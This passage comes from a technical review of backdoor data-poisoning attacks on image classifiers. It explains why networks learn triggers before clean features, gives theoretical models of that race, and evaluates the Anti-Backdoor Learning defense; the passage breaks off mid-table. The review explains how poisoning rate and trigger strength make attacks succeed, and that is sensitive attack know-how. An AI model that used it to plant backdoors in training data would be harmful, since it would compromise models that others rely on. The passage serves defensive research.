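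Agreement and norm were both much larger for poisoned examples than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength, especially in the early epochs. Wu and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the shared label, because all poisoned examples push the network toward one class while clean examples push it toward ten. They attribute the larger norms to the variety of the pictures, because the network has to map frogs, trucks and ships to the same class.

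The poisoned examples share a label as well as a trigger, so the comparison does not isolate the trigger's effect. The gradients of clean bird pictures, which also share a label, may agree more than those of a mixed clean set. Comparing the poisoned examples with clean examples of a single class would show how much of the agreement comes from the label alone.

The gradients do help explain the effect of the poisoning rate. If $r$ is the share of poisoned examples, the average gradient over the training set is

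$$g = (1 - r)\,g_{\text{clean}} + r\,g_{\text{poisoned}}$$

If 0.1% of the training examples are poisoned, their average gradient must be 999 times as large as that of the clean examples to contribute equally to the updates. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that a few poisoned examples could not dominate the updates, even when their gradients were large and consistent.

The earlier version of the paper reports that both gradient measures shrank for poisoned examples as the poisoning rate or the trigger strength increased, but the later version omits this. A decrease would make sense, because an example's gradient shrinks once the network fits it. Gradients recorded at a given epoch therefore reflect both how much the network still has to learn and how strongly an example influenced the network earlier.

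### What the network retains of a poisoned picture

Two poisoned pictures can have the same loss even if the network processes them differently. For one frog labeled "bird", its internal representation may keep the frog as well as the patch, and for another only the patch. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, tried to measure this difference with mutual information, which expresses how much one variable reveals about another:

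$$I(X;T) = \sum_{x,t} p(x,t)\,\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent. Here $X$ is the input picture and $T$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer, so $I(X;T)$ measures how much information about the picture that layer retains. The researchers also estimated the mutual information between $T$ and the network's predicted probabilities, which they interpret as a sign of how certain the predictions are.

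An ordinary network gives every picture a slightly different representation, so in principle the representation is enough to identify the picture. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise inside a ResNet-18 during training, so that small differences no longer carried information. They trained it on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and estimated mutual information at selected epochs, separately for each class and for the poisoned examples. The poisoning rate was 10% for attacks that change labels and 25% of the target class for the clean-label attack (CL).

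They divided training into early learning, a transition, a compression phase in which the network discards detail, and final convergence. The attacks differed across these phases:

- With BadNets, the poisoned pictures quickly formed a separate group, which later split into smaller groups. Their representations kept more information about the input than those of clean pictures, even after compression.
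- With Blend, the poisoned pictures also separated early, but the network soon discarded nearly everything except the trigger.
- With WaNet, poisoned and clean pictures were mixed at first and began to separate only during compression.
- With CL, the poisoned pictures started out scattered among several classes and gradually merged with the target class.

A low early loss can thus occur with quite different internal processing. The estimates do not show exactly when the learning happened, because the researchers measured only some epochs and did not compare their measurements with the loss of individual pictures.

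When the poisoned share of the training set was lowered to 1%, the network kept almost no information about the input for Blend and WaNet pictures, and its predictions on poisoned BadNets and CL pictures became less certain. The general patterns were similar on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and with half as much added noise. On another network, VGG16, the poisoned BadNets pictures stood out less from the clean ones.

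Some of the differences have other possible causes. In the attacks that change labels, the poisoned group contains pictures from all ten classes, while each clean group contains only one. This greater variety could by itself raise the amount of input information for BadNets, but it can't explain why Blend, with the same mixture of classes, gave such a low value. Liu and colleagues tested their estimator on the relation between the presence of a trigger and the label, and got 0.1929 when the exact value was 0.1936. The close match is reassuring, but this quantity is much simpler than the information in a whole picture.

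The study tested six attacks but describes the phases only for these four. For the other two, Adap-Blend (a variant of Blend) and FTrojan (which alters a picture's frequencies), it gives a summary score of how much the target class differs from the others over training. A lower score means the attack stands out less. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, BadNets had the lowest score at 0.28 and FTrojan the highest at 0.55, even though people can easily see the BadNets patch but not FTrojan's change. The ranking depends on the setting, since CL scored lower than BadNets on SVHN and on CIFAR-10 with less poison. The score also doesn't reflect the direction or timing of the differences, so it is unsuitable for comparing learning speed.

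### Whether poison learned sooner does more harm

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that attacks meant to ruin a model's accuracy worked better when the training loss fell below 0.5 sooner. Besides comparing existing attacks, they built patterns whose complexity they could vary. In one family, they added the same faint pattern of smooth color variations to every picture of a class. As the patterns gained finer detail, networks appeared to learn them more slowly, and peak test accuracy tended to rise, reaching 76% for the most detailed pattern.

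In another family, the pattern was made of flat patches of color. Peak accuracy was 76% with one patch, fell to about 25% with 4 or 16 patches, and rose again to 67% with 1,024. Yet the researchers report that networks generally learned patterns with more patches sooner. If this holds for the largest numbers of patches, networks learned those patterns faster even though the attack was weaker. The threshold of 0.5 is also coarse, because nearly 85% of the attacks reached it by epoch 10.

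These attacks alter every training picture, so there are no clean examples whose loss can be compared with that of the poisoned ones. Once a network has quickly learned the added pattern, further training also does little to teach it what the pictures show. In a backdoor attack, the clean pictures still teach it the ordinary task.

For backdoors, a trigger that is easier to learn can even be less effective. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) varied the strength of the 2×2-pixel trigger used to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. As the trigger got stronger, the attack success rate rose to a peak and then declined. One possible reason is that the network classifies strongly marked examples so easily that they have less influence on its weights. An attacker who can show only a faint trigger at test time, such as a small sticker on a road sign, may therefore do better with a moderate trigger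 in training. A network would probably also learn a moderate trigger later than a strong one.

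## Why triggers are learned early and random wrong labels late

Research on labeling errors has found that networks fit mislabeled examples last, such as a picture of a frog labeled "bird". But if that picture has a patch in its corner, and the training set has enough other pictures with the same patch and label, networks often fit it first. The label is wrong in both cases, so it can't explain the order by itself. Unlike randomly mislabeled pictures, poisoned ones all share a pattern that predicts their label.

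### The clean-first order

The finding about labeling errors comes from research on memorization. Researchers already knew that a network can fit a training set with random labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues asked whether networks fit real data the same way. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on versions in which they replaced labels with random ones or pictures with random pixels.

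In one experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained a small network for a single epoch, repeated this 100 times with different starting weights, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run. When the pictures were random pixels, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would produce. The researchers suggest that the easy examples fit simple patterns, which the network reliably learns within the first epoch.

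They also measured how long a network took to fit its whole training set. Noise made this slower, and adding examples lengthened training much more for noise than for real data. The network has to memorize each new picture of random pixels separately, whereas a new ordinary picture of a 7 mostly repeats what it has already learned from other 7s.

Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual ones. This means networks learn clean examples before mislabeled ones only if the wrong labels follow no simple pattern. A trigger is a simple pattern that hundreds or thousands of examples may share, which suggests that a network should learn it early. The study did not test triggers, but its conclusion fits well with the fact that networks learn poisoned examples early.

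Other researchers used the clean-first order to filter out labeling errors. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, trained two networks side by side. In each batch, each network picked the examples on which its own loss was lowest, and the other network trained on that selection. The exchange keeps a network from training on its own mistaken choices. The share of each batch that the networks kept in epoch $T$ was

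$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \min\left(\frac{T}{10},\, 1\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the share of wrong labels, which the method assumes is known. With 45% wrong labels, the networks keep 77.5% of each batch at epoch 5 and 55% from epoch 10 onward. They drop more examples as training continues because a network that trains long enough eventually memorizes the wrong labels too, and their loss is then no longer high.

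On MNIST, the method raised test accuracy from 66% with ordinary training to 91% when half of the labels were wrong at random, and from 57% to 88% when 45% of the labels in each class were changed to the same other class. But it relies on low early loss as a sign of a correct label. If a network learns a trigger first, the method keeps the poisoned pictures and discards difficult clean ones. Any defense that treats poison as ordinary label noise has this problem.

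### Trimmed-loss training

One defense nevertheless used this rule successfully against backdoors. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) found from accuracy curves that networks learned clean examples before bad ones, whether the bad examples came from random labeling errors, systematic errors (where all the errors in a class carry the same wrong label), or a backdoor attack. This paper is the preprint of the 2019 work that conflicts with the loss curves of Li and colleagues.

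Their method tries to find both a set of weights $\theta$ and a subset $S$ of the training data that together give the lowest loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{|S| = \alpha n}\ \sum_{i \in S} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\alpha$ is the share to keep, and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Solving this exactly is generally too hard, so the method trains a network, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, trains a new network on those, and repeats.

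For the backdoor test, Shen and Sanghavi added an X- or L-shaped watermark to CIFAR-10 pictures from one class and labeled them as another. They poisoned 250 pictures, equal to 5% of the target class. They kept 98% of the data in each round, which removed about 1,000 pictures, four times the number poisoned. They stopped training early in the first four rounds and trained fully in the last.

In the four reported attacks, the attack success rate fell from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3%, while clean accuracy stayed near 90%. Without early stopping, the defense performed poorly. The drop in attack success is stronger evidence for the clean-first order than the accuracy curves alone, because discarding the highest-loss examples would not have removed the backdoor if the poisoned pictures had been among the lowest-loss examples.

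Shen and Sanghavi prove that the method comes close to the correct solution for certain simple models, including linear regression, when enough of the data is clean. Their proofs assume that only the outputs are wrong, so they do not cover the backdoor test, where the attack alters both inputs and outputs. Shen and Sanghavi end by asking why networks fit clean data first and when they would not.

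Several differences could explain why Li and colleagues found the opposite order, but the choice of metric probably matters little. Li and colleagues plotted loss and Shen and Sanghavi plotted accuracy, yet the trimming ranks examples by loss and still removed the poison. Random cropping, which Wu and colleagues suspect caused their exceptional BadNets runs, is also unlikely to explain the result for at least some of the attacks. One of the watermarks that Shen and Sanghavi show is near the middle of the picture, where a crop would rarely remove it.

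The amount of poison is a more likely explanation. Shen and Sanghavi poisoned 250 pictures, or 0.5% of the training set, while the nine attacks in Li and colleagues' main comparison used 5,000. However, Li and colleagues also ran BadNets with 500 poisoned pictures, only twice as many as Shen and Sanghavi, so the shape of the trigger or the choice of a single source class may also have contributed. Changing only the number of poisoned pictures, from 250 to 5,000, could test the effect of the amount.

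### A linear example

A small calculation shows how the amount of poison could reverse the order of learning. It is only an illustration and assumes a linear classifier, two classes labeled +1 and −1, and $N$ training examples.

Each clean example is $x = y\,a\,e_1$, where $y$ is its label, $e_1$ is a unit vector representing the picture's content, and $a$ is the strength of that content. An attacker takes $m$ examples from class −1, adds a trigger of strength $s$ in a direction $u$ perpendicular to $e_1$, and changes their labels to +1. Each poisoned example is therefore $x = -a\,e_1 + s\,u$. Its content still matches class −1, so only the trigger supports the label +1.

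The margin of an example is $y\,(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is the vector of the classifier's weights. If the margin is positive, the classifier predicts the label in the training set. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is $\ln(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, so a larger margin means a lower loss.

Training starts with all weights at zero. Every margin is then 0 and every loss is 0.69. The gradient of the loss on one example is $-yx/2$, so a single step of size $\eta$ on the average loss gives

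$$w = \frac{\eta}{2N}\Big[(N - 2m)\,a\,e_1 + m\,s\,u\Big]$$

The factor $N - 2m$ appears because $N - m$ clean examples push the weights along $e_1$ and $m$ poisoned ones push them the opposite way. The margins after this step are

$$\text{clean: } \frac{\eta\,a^2 (N-2m)}{2N} \qquad\qquad \text{poisoned: } \frac{\eta\left[s^2 m - a^2 (N-2m)\right]}{2N}$$

The poisoned examples have the lower loss if

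$$s^2 m > 2a^2 (N - 2m)$$

The trigger's strength counts twice, once when the poisoned examples change the weights and again when the classifier applies those weights to a poisoned example. The number $m$ appears because every poisoned example pushes the weights in the same direction $u$, so each one helps the classifier fit the others.

With $N = 50{,}000$ and 5,000 poisoned examples, $s^2/a^2$ must exceed 16, so the trigger must be more than four times as strong as the content. With 150 poisoned examples, $s^2/a^2$ must exceed about 663, so the trigger must be about 26 times as strong. With Shen and Sanghavi's 250 poisoned examples, $s^2/a^2$ must exceed 396, so the trigger must be about 20 times as strong.

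Suppose that the $m$ examples are mislabeled instead of poisoned. Each has the content of class −1, the label +1 and some private detail of strength $b$, such as an unusual background, in a direction that no other example shares. The classifier can learn to use this detail only from that example, so $s^2 m$ in the formula for the poisoned margin becomes $b^2$. With 5,000 mislabeled examples, the private detail would have to be more than 280 times as strong as the content for a mislabeled example to have a lower loss than a clean one.

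The table gives the losses after one step for $a = 1$, $s = b = 5$ and $\eta = 1$. The poisoned and mislabeled examples are in separate training sets, but the clean loss is the same in both.

| Examples with a wrong label | Clean loss | Poisoned loss | Mislabeled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 250 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

With 5,000 wrong labels, the poisoned examples have the lowest loss and the mislabeled ones the highest. With 250, the poisoned examples have almost as high a loss as the mislabeled ones, so a defender who discards the highest-loss examples would remove them. The same trigger can therefore produce both Li and colleagues' order and Shen and Sanghavi's.

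The calculation also covers systematic labeling errors. If examples of class −1 carry the label +1 without any trigger or private detail, their margin is exactly the negative of the clean margin, so they lag behind as long as they make up less than half of the data. A wrong label is learned early only if it is supported by a pattern that the clean examples do not contradict. These errors share a pattern, but the correctly labeled examples contain the same pattern and outnumber them. Shen and Sanghavi likewise found that clean examples came first even when 40% of the labels were systematically wrong.

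After the first step, the classifier can still learn the trigger once it has fitted most of the clean data, because logistic loss gives more weight to examples with a low margin. In the second step of the 250-example case, each poisoned example counts about 1.6 times as much as a clean one. Learning the trigger late would explain how an attack can succeed almost every time after full training even though its poisoned examples had a high loss at first.

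Linear networks with several layers learn in a similar order. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) summarizes earlier theory showing that such networks, trained with squared error, first learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs and memorize noise late. Every poisoned example strengthens the same correlation between the trigger and the target class, while details unique to individual examples create many weak correlations.

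The example probably makes the attacker's task look too hard, because all its clean examples share a single feature. Real birds differ in shape, color and background. Suppose the clean content is divided evenly among $K$ features at right angles to one another, with each example containing one of them. The poisoned examples then have the lower loss if

$$s^2 m > \frac{2a^2 (N-2m)}{K}$$

With 100 features, 150 poisoned examples need $s^2/a^2$ to exceed 6.6 instead of 663, because the trigger competes only with the clean examples that share one feature rather than with the whole clean dataset.

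### A race between the trigger and the clean features

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for a two-layer convolutional network. In their model, each image consists of patches. One patch contains one of $K$ features, with a plus or minus sign that gives the class, and the others contain random noise. The attacker replaces a noise patch with a trigger and changes the label to the target class.

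The network compares every patch with a set of filters, which are its trainable weights. As long as a filter matches a patch only weakly, its response is proportional to the cube of the match, so learning starts slowly and then speeds up. Let $g$ be the match between a filter and the trigger $v$, and let $n_p$ of the $n$ training examples be poisoned. Early in training, leaving out constants,

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \frac{n_p}{n}\,\lVert v \rVert^2 g^2$$

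The match grows faster with more poison, with a stronger trigger, and as the match itself improves. Solving this equation, and the corresponding one for a clean feature $u$, gives the approximate time at which the network has learned each:

$$T_{\text{trigger}} \approx \frac{n}{n_p\,\sigma_0 \lVert v \rVert^3} \qquad\qquad T_{\text{feature}} \approx \frac{K}{\sigma_0 \lVert u \rVert^3}$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the typical size of the random starting weights, and the second formula assumes that poison is rare. Li and Liu compare the process to a race. A clean feature appears in $n/K$ examples and the trigger in $n_p$, so if the two are equally strong, the network first learns whichever appears more often. In a dataset of 50,000 pictures with 1,000 features, each feature appears in 50 pictures, so the network would learn an equally strong trigger that appears in 250 pictures well before the clean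 features.

They prove that, for clean features of length 1, the network reaches a high attack success rate before it reaches high clean accuracy if $n_p \lVert v \rVert^2$ is much larger than $n/K$. Apart from constants, this is the same condition as in the linear example with $K$ features. Unlike most theories of backdoors, the theorem directly addresses the speed of learning.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. There are two classes, all clean features are equally strong and equally common, and the trigger is at right angles to all of them. The network has far more weights than there are examples, its second layer is fixed, and poison makes up a vanishing share of the data. The result also describes the limit of very large numbers of weights and examples, so it can't predict whether 250 poisoned pictures are enough on CIFAR-10. The prediction depends heavily on $K$, and nobody knows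 its value for real photographs.

The theory also helps explain why the attack still works after the network has learned the clean task. A poisoned picture still contains a feature of its original class, which counts against its false label. To fit such pictures, the network has to give the trigger more weight than the feature, so the trained network follows the trigger when the two conflict.

Li and Liu also tested ordinary networks. With BadNets at a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, the loss fell faster on poisoned data than on clean data during the first five epochs, and the average gradient of the poisoned data was larger. An average gradient can be large because the individual gradients are large or because they point the same way, and Wu and colleagues found both under the Blend attack.

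On MNIST, Li and Liu recorded the time after which the attack success rate stayed above 95%, presumably in epochs. With 10,000 training examples, this was 18 at a poisoning rate of 2%, 11 at 5% and 9 at 10%. More poison sped up learning, as the theory predicts, but by less than expected. Under the formula, the time is roughly proportional to $n/n_p$, so raising the rate from 2% to 10% would cut it to a fifth, but it fell only by half. The formula describes the early phase of training with rare poison, so some difference is to be expected. Li and Liu did not report when the network learned the clean digits, so these times do not show whether it learned the trigger first.

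### Theories of the finished attack

Other recent theories explain why backdoors succeed without describing when a network learns them. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, which derived the trade-off between poisoning rate and trigger strength, studies a single neuron that computes

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(q \cdot x)^2 + c$$

The sign of $f$ gives the class. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term responds to one chosen direction $q$, and $\beta$ sets the strength and sign of the response. On clean data the best $\beta$ is zero. Poisoned data makes $\beta$ nonzero, and the squared term then detects the trigger.

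With the linear term alone, the attack success rate depends on $r\alpha^2$ when poison is rare, where $r$ is the poisoning rate and $\alpha$ is the trigger strength. This is the same combination as $s^2 m$ in the linear example, so the same quantity governs both the first training step and the finished classifier. With the squared term added, the success rate depends on $r\alpha^4$. On artificial data modeled on the digits 3 and 8, with 1% poison and a trigger strength of 1, the attack success rate was 15% with the linear term alone and 97% with the squared term added.

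The paper solves for the weights that minimize squared error on unlimited data, so its analysis does not include training time. It also assumes two classes with bell-shaped noise and sets $q$ to the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger. That last assumption seems reasonable for this model, because when the researchers trained the direction along with the other weights, its match with the trigger was between 64% and 95% of the maximum. But the result explains only why a finished attack can succeed with little poison, not when in training the network learns the detector.

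A theory of how well a trigger works after training can be a poor guide to how quickly the network learns it. For regularized linear classifiers, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* proves that the trained weights match the trigger most closely at a moderate trigger strength. In the one-step example above, by contrast, a stronger trigger always gives the poisoned examples a larger margin.

### Gradients in a network with a shortcut

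Zhu and colleagues added a two-layer shortcut to a larger network and measured gradients to explain why the shortcut learns triggers so early. For each group of examples, they compared the gradients at the outputs of the shortcut and the main network. They did this for eight attacks, from random starting weights up to epoch 6.

The ratio between the two gradients started close to 1 for both poisoned and clean examples. It stayed near 1 for clean examples, but for poisoned examples it rose to more than 20 under BadNets and to more than 1,000 under SIG and PCBA, another clean-label attack. The ratio compares two parts of the network on the same examples, so a value of 1,000 does not mean that poisoned examples had gradients 1,000 times as large as clean ones.

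Zhu and colleagues give three reasons for the rise. All poisoned examples contain the same trigger, so their gradients add up instead of partly canceling. The shortcut is small, so it learns simple patterns more readily than the main network does. It also contains an attention layer, which strengthens the gradient from the trigger by increasing the response to important parts of the image. Once the shortcut has fitted the poisoned examples, their loss is low and the main network has little left to learn from them.

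The first step is the same effect as the factor $m$ in the linear example. The other two concern the design of the shortcut, and the measurements can't separate them. Zhu and colleagues included the attention layer to help the shortcut find triggers, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly a small network would favor the trigger without it. They also support their claim that the shortcut is more sensitive with earlier work on simple patterns, not a mathematical derivation.

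The ratio itself is hard to interpret. Let $p_s$ be the probability that the shortcut gives to the label in the training set, and $p_m$ the probability that the main network gives to it. With two classes and equal weight on both parts, the ratio works out to

$$\frac{p_s (1 - p_s)}{p_m (1 - p_m)}$$

At random starting weights, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the ratio must be close to 1 whatever the data. Suppose that later in training $p_s = 0.9$. The ratio is about 90 if $p_m = 0.001$, meaning the main network has not learned the trigger and confidently predicts another class. But the ratio is also about 90 if $p_m = 0.999$, meaning the main network has fitted the example even better than the shortcut has. A high ratio therefore doesn't prove that only the shortcut has learned the backdoor.

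The two cases are especially hard to tell apart for clean-label attacks such as SIG, because the main network can reach a high $p_m$ by recognizing the picture's real content. The shortcut's higher attack success rate in early epochs is easier to interpret.

Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as temporary, because the main network eventually learns the backdoor too unless the training procedure keeps the two parts separate. Their measurements concern the speed of learning, but they mainly show which part of a specially built network learns a trigger first, so they give only indirect evidence on why an ordinary network fits poisoned examples before clean ones.

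## Anti-backdoor learning: isolation by early loss, then unlearning

Li and colleagues based their defense, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), on the early drop in loss on poisoned examples. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, sets aside the few examples with the lowest loss, and later uses them to remove the backdoor from the same network. The defender needs no trusted images and doesn't have to find every poisoned example.

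If the defender knew which examples were poisoned, the network could train on this loss:

$$\text{average loss on clean examples} \;-\; \text{average loss on poisoned examples}$$

Minimizing it lowers the first average and raises the second, so the network learns the ordinary task and moves away from the attacker's labels. Since the defender doesn't know, ABL first has to collect a small set of likely suspects. On CIFAR-10 the procedure takes 100 epochs:

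1. For 20 epochs, the network trains on all 50,000 pictures with a modified loss that keeps most clean pictures from reaching a low loss.
2. The defender ranks the pictures by loss and isolates the lowest 1%, which is 500 pictures.
3. For 60 epochs, the network trains in the ordinary way, with data augmentation, to recover its clean accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, gradient ascent raises the loss on the isolated pictures, at a learning rate of 0.0001.

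### A loss that stalls clean examples

For an example with cross-entropy loss $\ell$, the modified loss in the first 20 epochs is

$$\ell_{\text{LGA}} = \operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell$$

where the sign is +1 if $\ell$ is above the threshold $\gamma$ and −1 if it is below. LGA stands for local gradient ascent. Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61.

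While an example's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss falls below 0.5, the sign flips and training raises it instead. If a clean picture's loss dips to 0.4, training pushes it back above 0.5 and then lowers it again, so the loss hovers around the threshold.

The rule applies to poisoned examples too, so it isn't obvious why their loss should end up any lower than that of clean examples. Li and colleagues say only that poisoned examples escape the threshold because their loss falls so much faster. The size of the gradient may explain how this happens. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the network's score for the labeled class has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to that class.

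| Loss | Probability of the label | Modified loss | Direction of the push | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 | Down | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Down | 0.45 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.40 | Up | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.01 | Up | 0.01 |

At a loss of 0.01, the upward push is about a fortieth of what it is just below the threshold, so an example whose loss falls that low tends to stay there. Poisoned examples can reach such a low loss because they share a trigger, so updates that lower the loss of those still above the threshold also lower the loss of those already below it. Updates on other pictures do less to lower a clean picture's loss.

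This is only a plausible mechanism, but Li and colleagues observed the outcome in experiments with BadNets on CIFAR-10. Thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 each kept the average clean loss well above the poisoned loss. Higher thresholds widened the gap but made training less stable, and a threshold that is too high keeps the network from learning the clean task.

### Precision of the isolated set

To measure how much the modified loss helps, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of each of three datasets with BadNets. They trained with the modified loss and with $\gamma = 0$, which is ordinary training, and isolated the 1% of examples with the lowest loss after epoch 20.

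| Dataset | Pictures isolated | Precision with ordinary loss | Precision with $\gamma$ of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 26% (130 poisoned) | 100% |
| GTSRB | about 392 | 89% (about 349 poisoned) | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | about 124 | 21% (about 26 poisoned) | 100% |

On the two photo datasets, ranking by ordinary loss found poisoned images at only two to three times the 10% rate expected from random selection. With the modified loss, every isolated image was poisoned, and thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 worked equally well. But on CIFAR-10, the isolated images included only 10% of all the poisoned ones.

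The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary loss, because Li and colleagues report these precisions only for epoch 20, and the recorded curves were furthest apart in the first few epochs. The figures don't show how well a defender could do by ranking the pictures after epoch 3 of ordinary training. Ordinary loss may have done so well on GTSRB because the learning rate there was 0.01, a tenth of the rate on the other two datasets, which may have left more clean signs unlearned at epoch 20.

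The modified loss makes the timing of isolation less critical. Li and colleagues repeated the whole defense on CIFAR-10 against BadNets, Trojan, Blend and Dynamic, with isolation after epoch 10, 20, 30 or 40. The final attack success rate, averaged over the four attacks, stayed between 10.3% and 12.0%. Isolation took about 230 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a tenth of the time for an ordinary training run.

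The perfect scores are for BadNets, the simplest attack. Li and colleagues compared their isolation method with activation clustering and spectral signatures on six attacks. Those two methods, which look for poisoned examples in the network's internal representations, worked well on BadNets and Trojan but poorly on Blend, Dynamic, SIG and CL. ABL had the highest average precision.

A separate group obtained similar results with a larger network, ResNet-18. *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue, 2023) used the modified loss to isolate 5% of CIFAR-10. Precision was close to the highest possible value for most of the five attacks tested, but lower for WaNet, with its extra warped pictures. Later tests of ABL as a detector cover a wider range of attacks and give more mixed results, with recall of 90.2% for Blend but only 1.8% for the hardest attack in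 *RPP* (2026).

### Flooding

The modified loss closely resembles an earlier technique with a different purpose. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, wanted to stop networks from becoming overconfident once they had fitted their training data. Their method, flooding, replaces the average loss $J$ of a batch with

$$\tilde{J} = |J - b| + b$$

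where $b$ is the flood level. Above $b$, training lowers the loss as usual. Below $b$, it raises the loss, so the average floats around the flood level and never reaches zero. On image benchmarks, Ishida and colleagues tried flood levels up to 0.10. When Li and colleagues tested flooding as a replacement for their own loss, they used 0.5, because they wanted to stop the network from fitting most clean pictures at all.

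Holland and Nakatani (2023), in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding*, write the flooding update as an ordinary gradient step multiplied by the sign of $J - b$. This is the LGA rule with $J$ as the average loss over the batch instead of the loss on one example, so the two methods are identical when each batch holds one example.

Because flooding applies its threshold to the average loss of a batch, it can leave the poisoned examples with a very low loss. Suppose a tenth of a batch is poisoned and has a loss of 0.01. If the clean pictures average about 0.55, the whole batch averages 0.5, and flooding with a threshold of 0.5 does nothing to raise the poisoned losses. A threshold on each example pushes those losses up directly, however weakly. *iFlood*, a variant of flooding, uses such a threshold to suppress confidence on examples that the network has fitted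 too well, which in a backdoored dataset would include the poisoned ones.

In the tests on CIFAR-10, LGA and flooding performed about equally against BadNets, Trojan, Blend and Dynamic, and LGA was slightly better against the last two, although one might expect flooding to isolate poison better. Keeping the clean loss up seems to matter much more than whether the threshold applies to examples or batches. BackdoorBench's implementation, *defense.abl*, offers both methods as settings.

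Li and colleagues also tried to restrain training with label smoothing, which trains the network to give the labeled class a probability somewhat below 1. They isolated the pictures on which the network was most confident. This defense did much worse against the Trojan, Blend and Dynamic attacks, perhaps because the network's confidence was similar on clean and poisoned pictures.

### Why deletion is not enough

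Deleting the 500 isolated pictures would leave 4,500 poisoned ones among the remaining 49,500, or about 9%. When Li and colleagues retrained a network from scratch without the isolated 1%, the attack success rate was still 100%.

They also tested other ways of using the isolated pictures against BadNets, and repeated each test isolating 20% of the training set instead of 1%. At 20%, the isolated set holds 10,000 pictures, which can include all the poisoned ones and include at least 5,000 clean ones.

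| Method | Attack success rate, 20% isolated | Attack success rate, 1% isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch without the isolated pictures | 11.21% | 100% |
| Fine-tune part of a network pretrained on ImageNet | 12.18% | 100% |
| Relabel the isolated pictures with a second network | 21.26% | 100% |
| Shuffle the labels of the isolated pictures | 30.23% | 99.98% |
| Fine-tune all layers on the remaining pictures | 99.12% | 100% |
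| Gradient ascent (ABL) | 3.04% | 3.04% |

With 1% of the pictures isolated, only gradient ascent worked, but isolating 20% made several simple methods fairly effective. Gradient ascent's results, including clean accuracy, are identical in the 1% and 20% columns and match the main experiment with 1% isolated, so the 20% column probably doesn't compare the methods on equal terms. This matters because, in a separate test of ABL with rates from 1% to 20%, Li and colleagues found that isolating more pictures lowered the attack success rate but also lowered clean accuracy, since more clean pictures ended up in the set that the network unlearns.

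### Gradient ascent on the isolated pictures

The loss for the unlearning stage is the ideal loss from the start of the procedure, with the isolated set standing in for the poisoned examples:

$$L_{\text{GGA}} = \text{average loss on the remaining pictures} \;-\; \text{average loss on the isolated pictures}$$

Global gradient ascent (GGA) has no threshold, so training keeps raising the loss on the isolated pictures until the stage ends.

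The 500 isolated pictures can outweigh the 4,500 poisoned pictures that were not isolated because the two averages have equal weight. Those 4,500 make up only one eleventh of the 49,500 pictures in the other average, so at equal loss, the push away from the backdoor is 11 times as strong as the pull toward it. All the poisoned pictures share one trigger and one target class, so what the network unlearns on the 500 carries over to the rest.

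The researchers' code release, *PyTorch Code for NeurIPS 2021 paper Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), includes training logs from a BadNets run. The attack success rate stayed at 100% throughout the logged epochs of ordinary training, then fell to 15.84% after one epoch of unlearning and to 0.30% after two. Clean accuracy fell from 93.24% to 91.80% over four epochs.

A second log also records the loss on triggered test pictures, measured against the attacker's label. It rose from 0.0007 to about 30 in five epochs, which corresponds to assigning that label a probability of around one in ten trillion. The network has learned that the patch rules out the target class. If it had only forgotten what the patch meant, it would still occasionally mistake a triggered truck for the target class. Li and colleagues don't report how often such a network classifies triggered pictures correctly.

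The released code may use a simpler loss than the formula. Its log has a progress line every 200 batches during ordinary training but none during unlearning, which is consistent with unlearning on only the 500 isolated pictures. In that case, only the small size and number of the updates would protect clean accuracy. The learning rate in the log is 0.0005, five times the rate in the paper. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports that the official code's rate caused a large drop in accuracy when the training data was clean, and lowers it to 0.0001.

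### Results against ten attacks

Li and colleagues tested the full defense on CIFAR-10 against ten attacks, each of which poisoned 10% of the data. Nine were the attacks whose loss curves they had recorded. The tenth, the composite backdoor attack (CBA), uses a mixture of ordinary image features as its trigger instead of an added pattern. The defense lowered the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%.

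| Attack | Attack success rate after ABL | Clean accuracy after ABL |
|---|---|---|
| CL | 0% | 89.03% |
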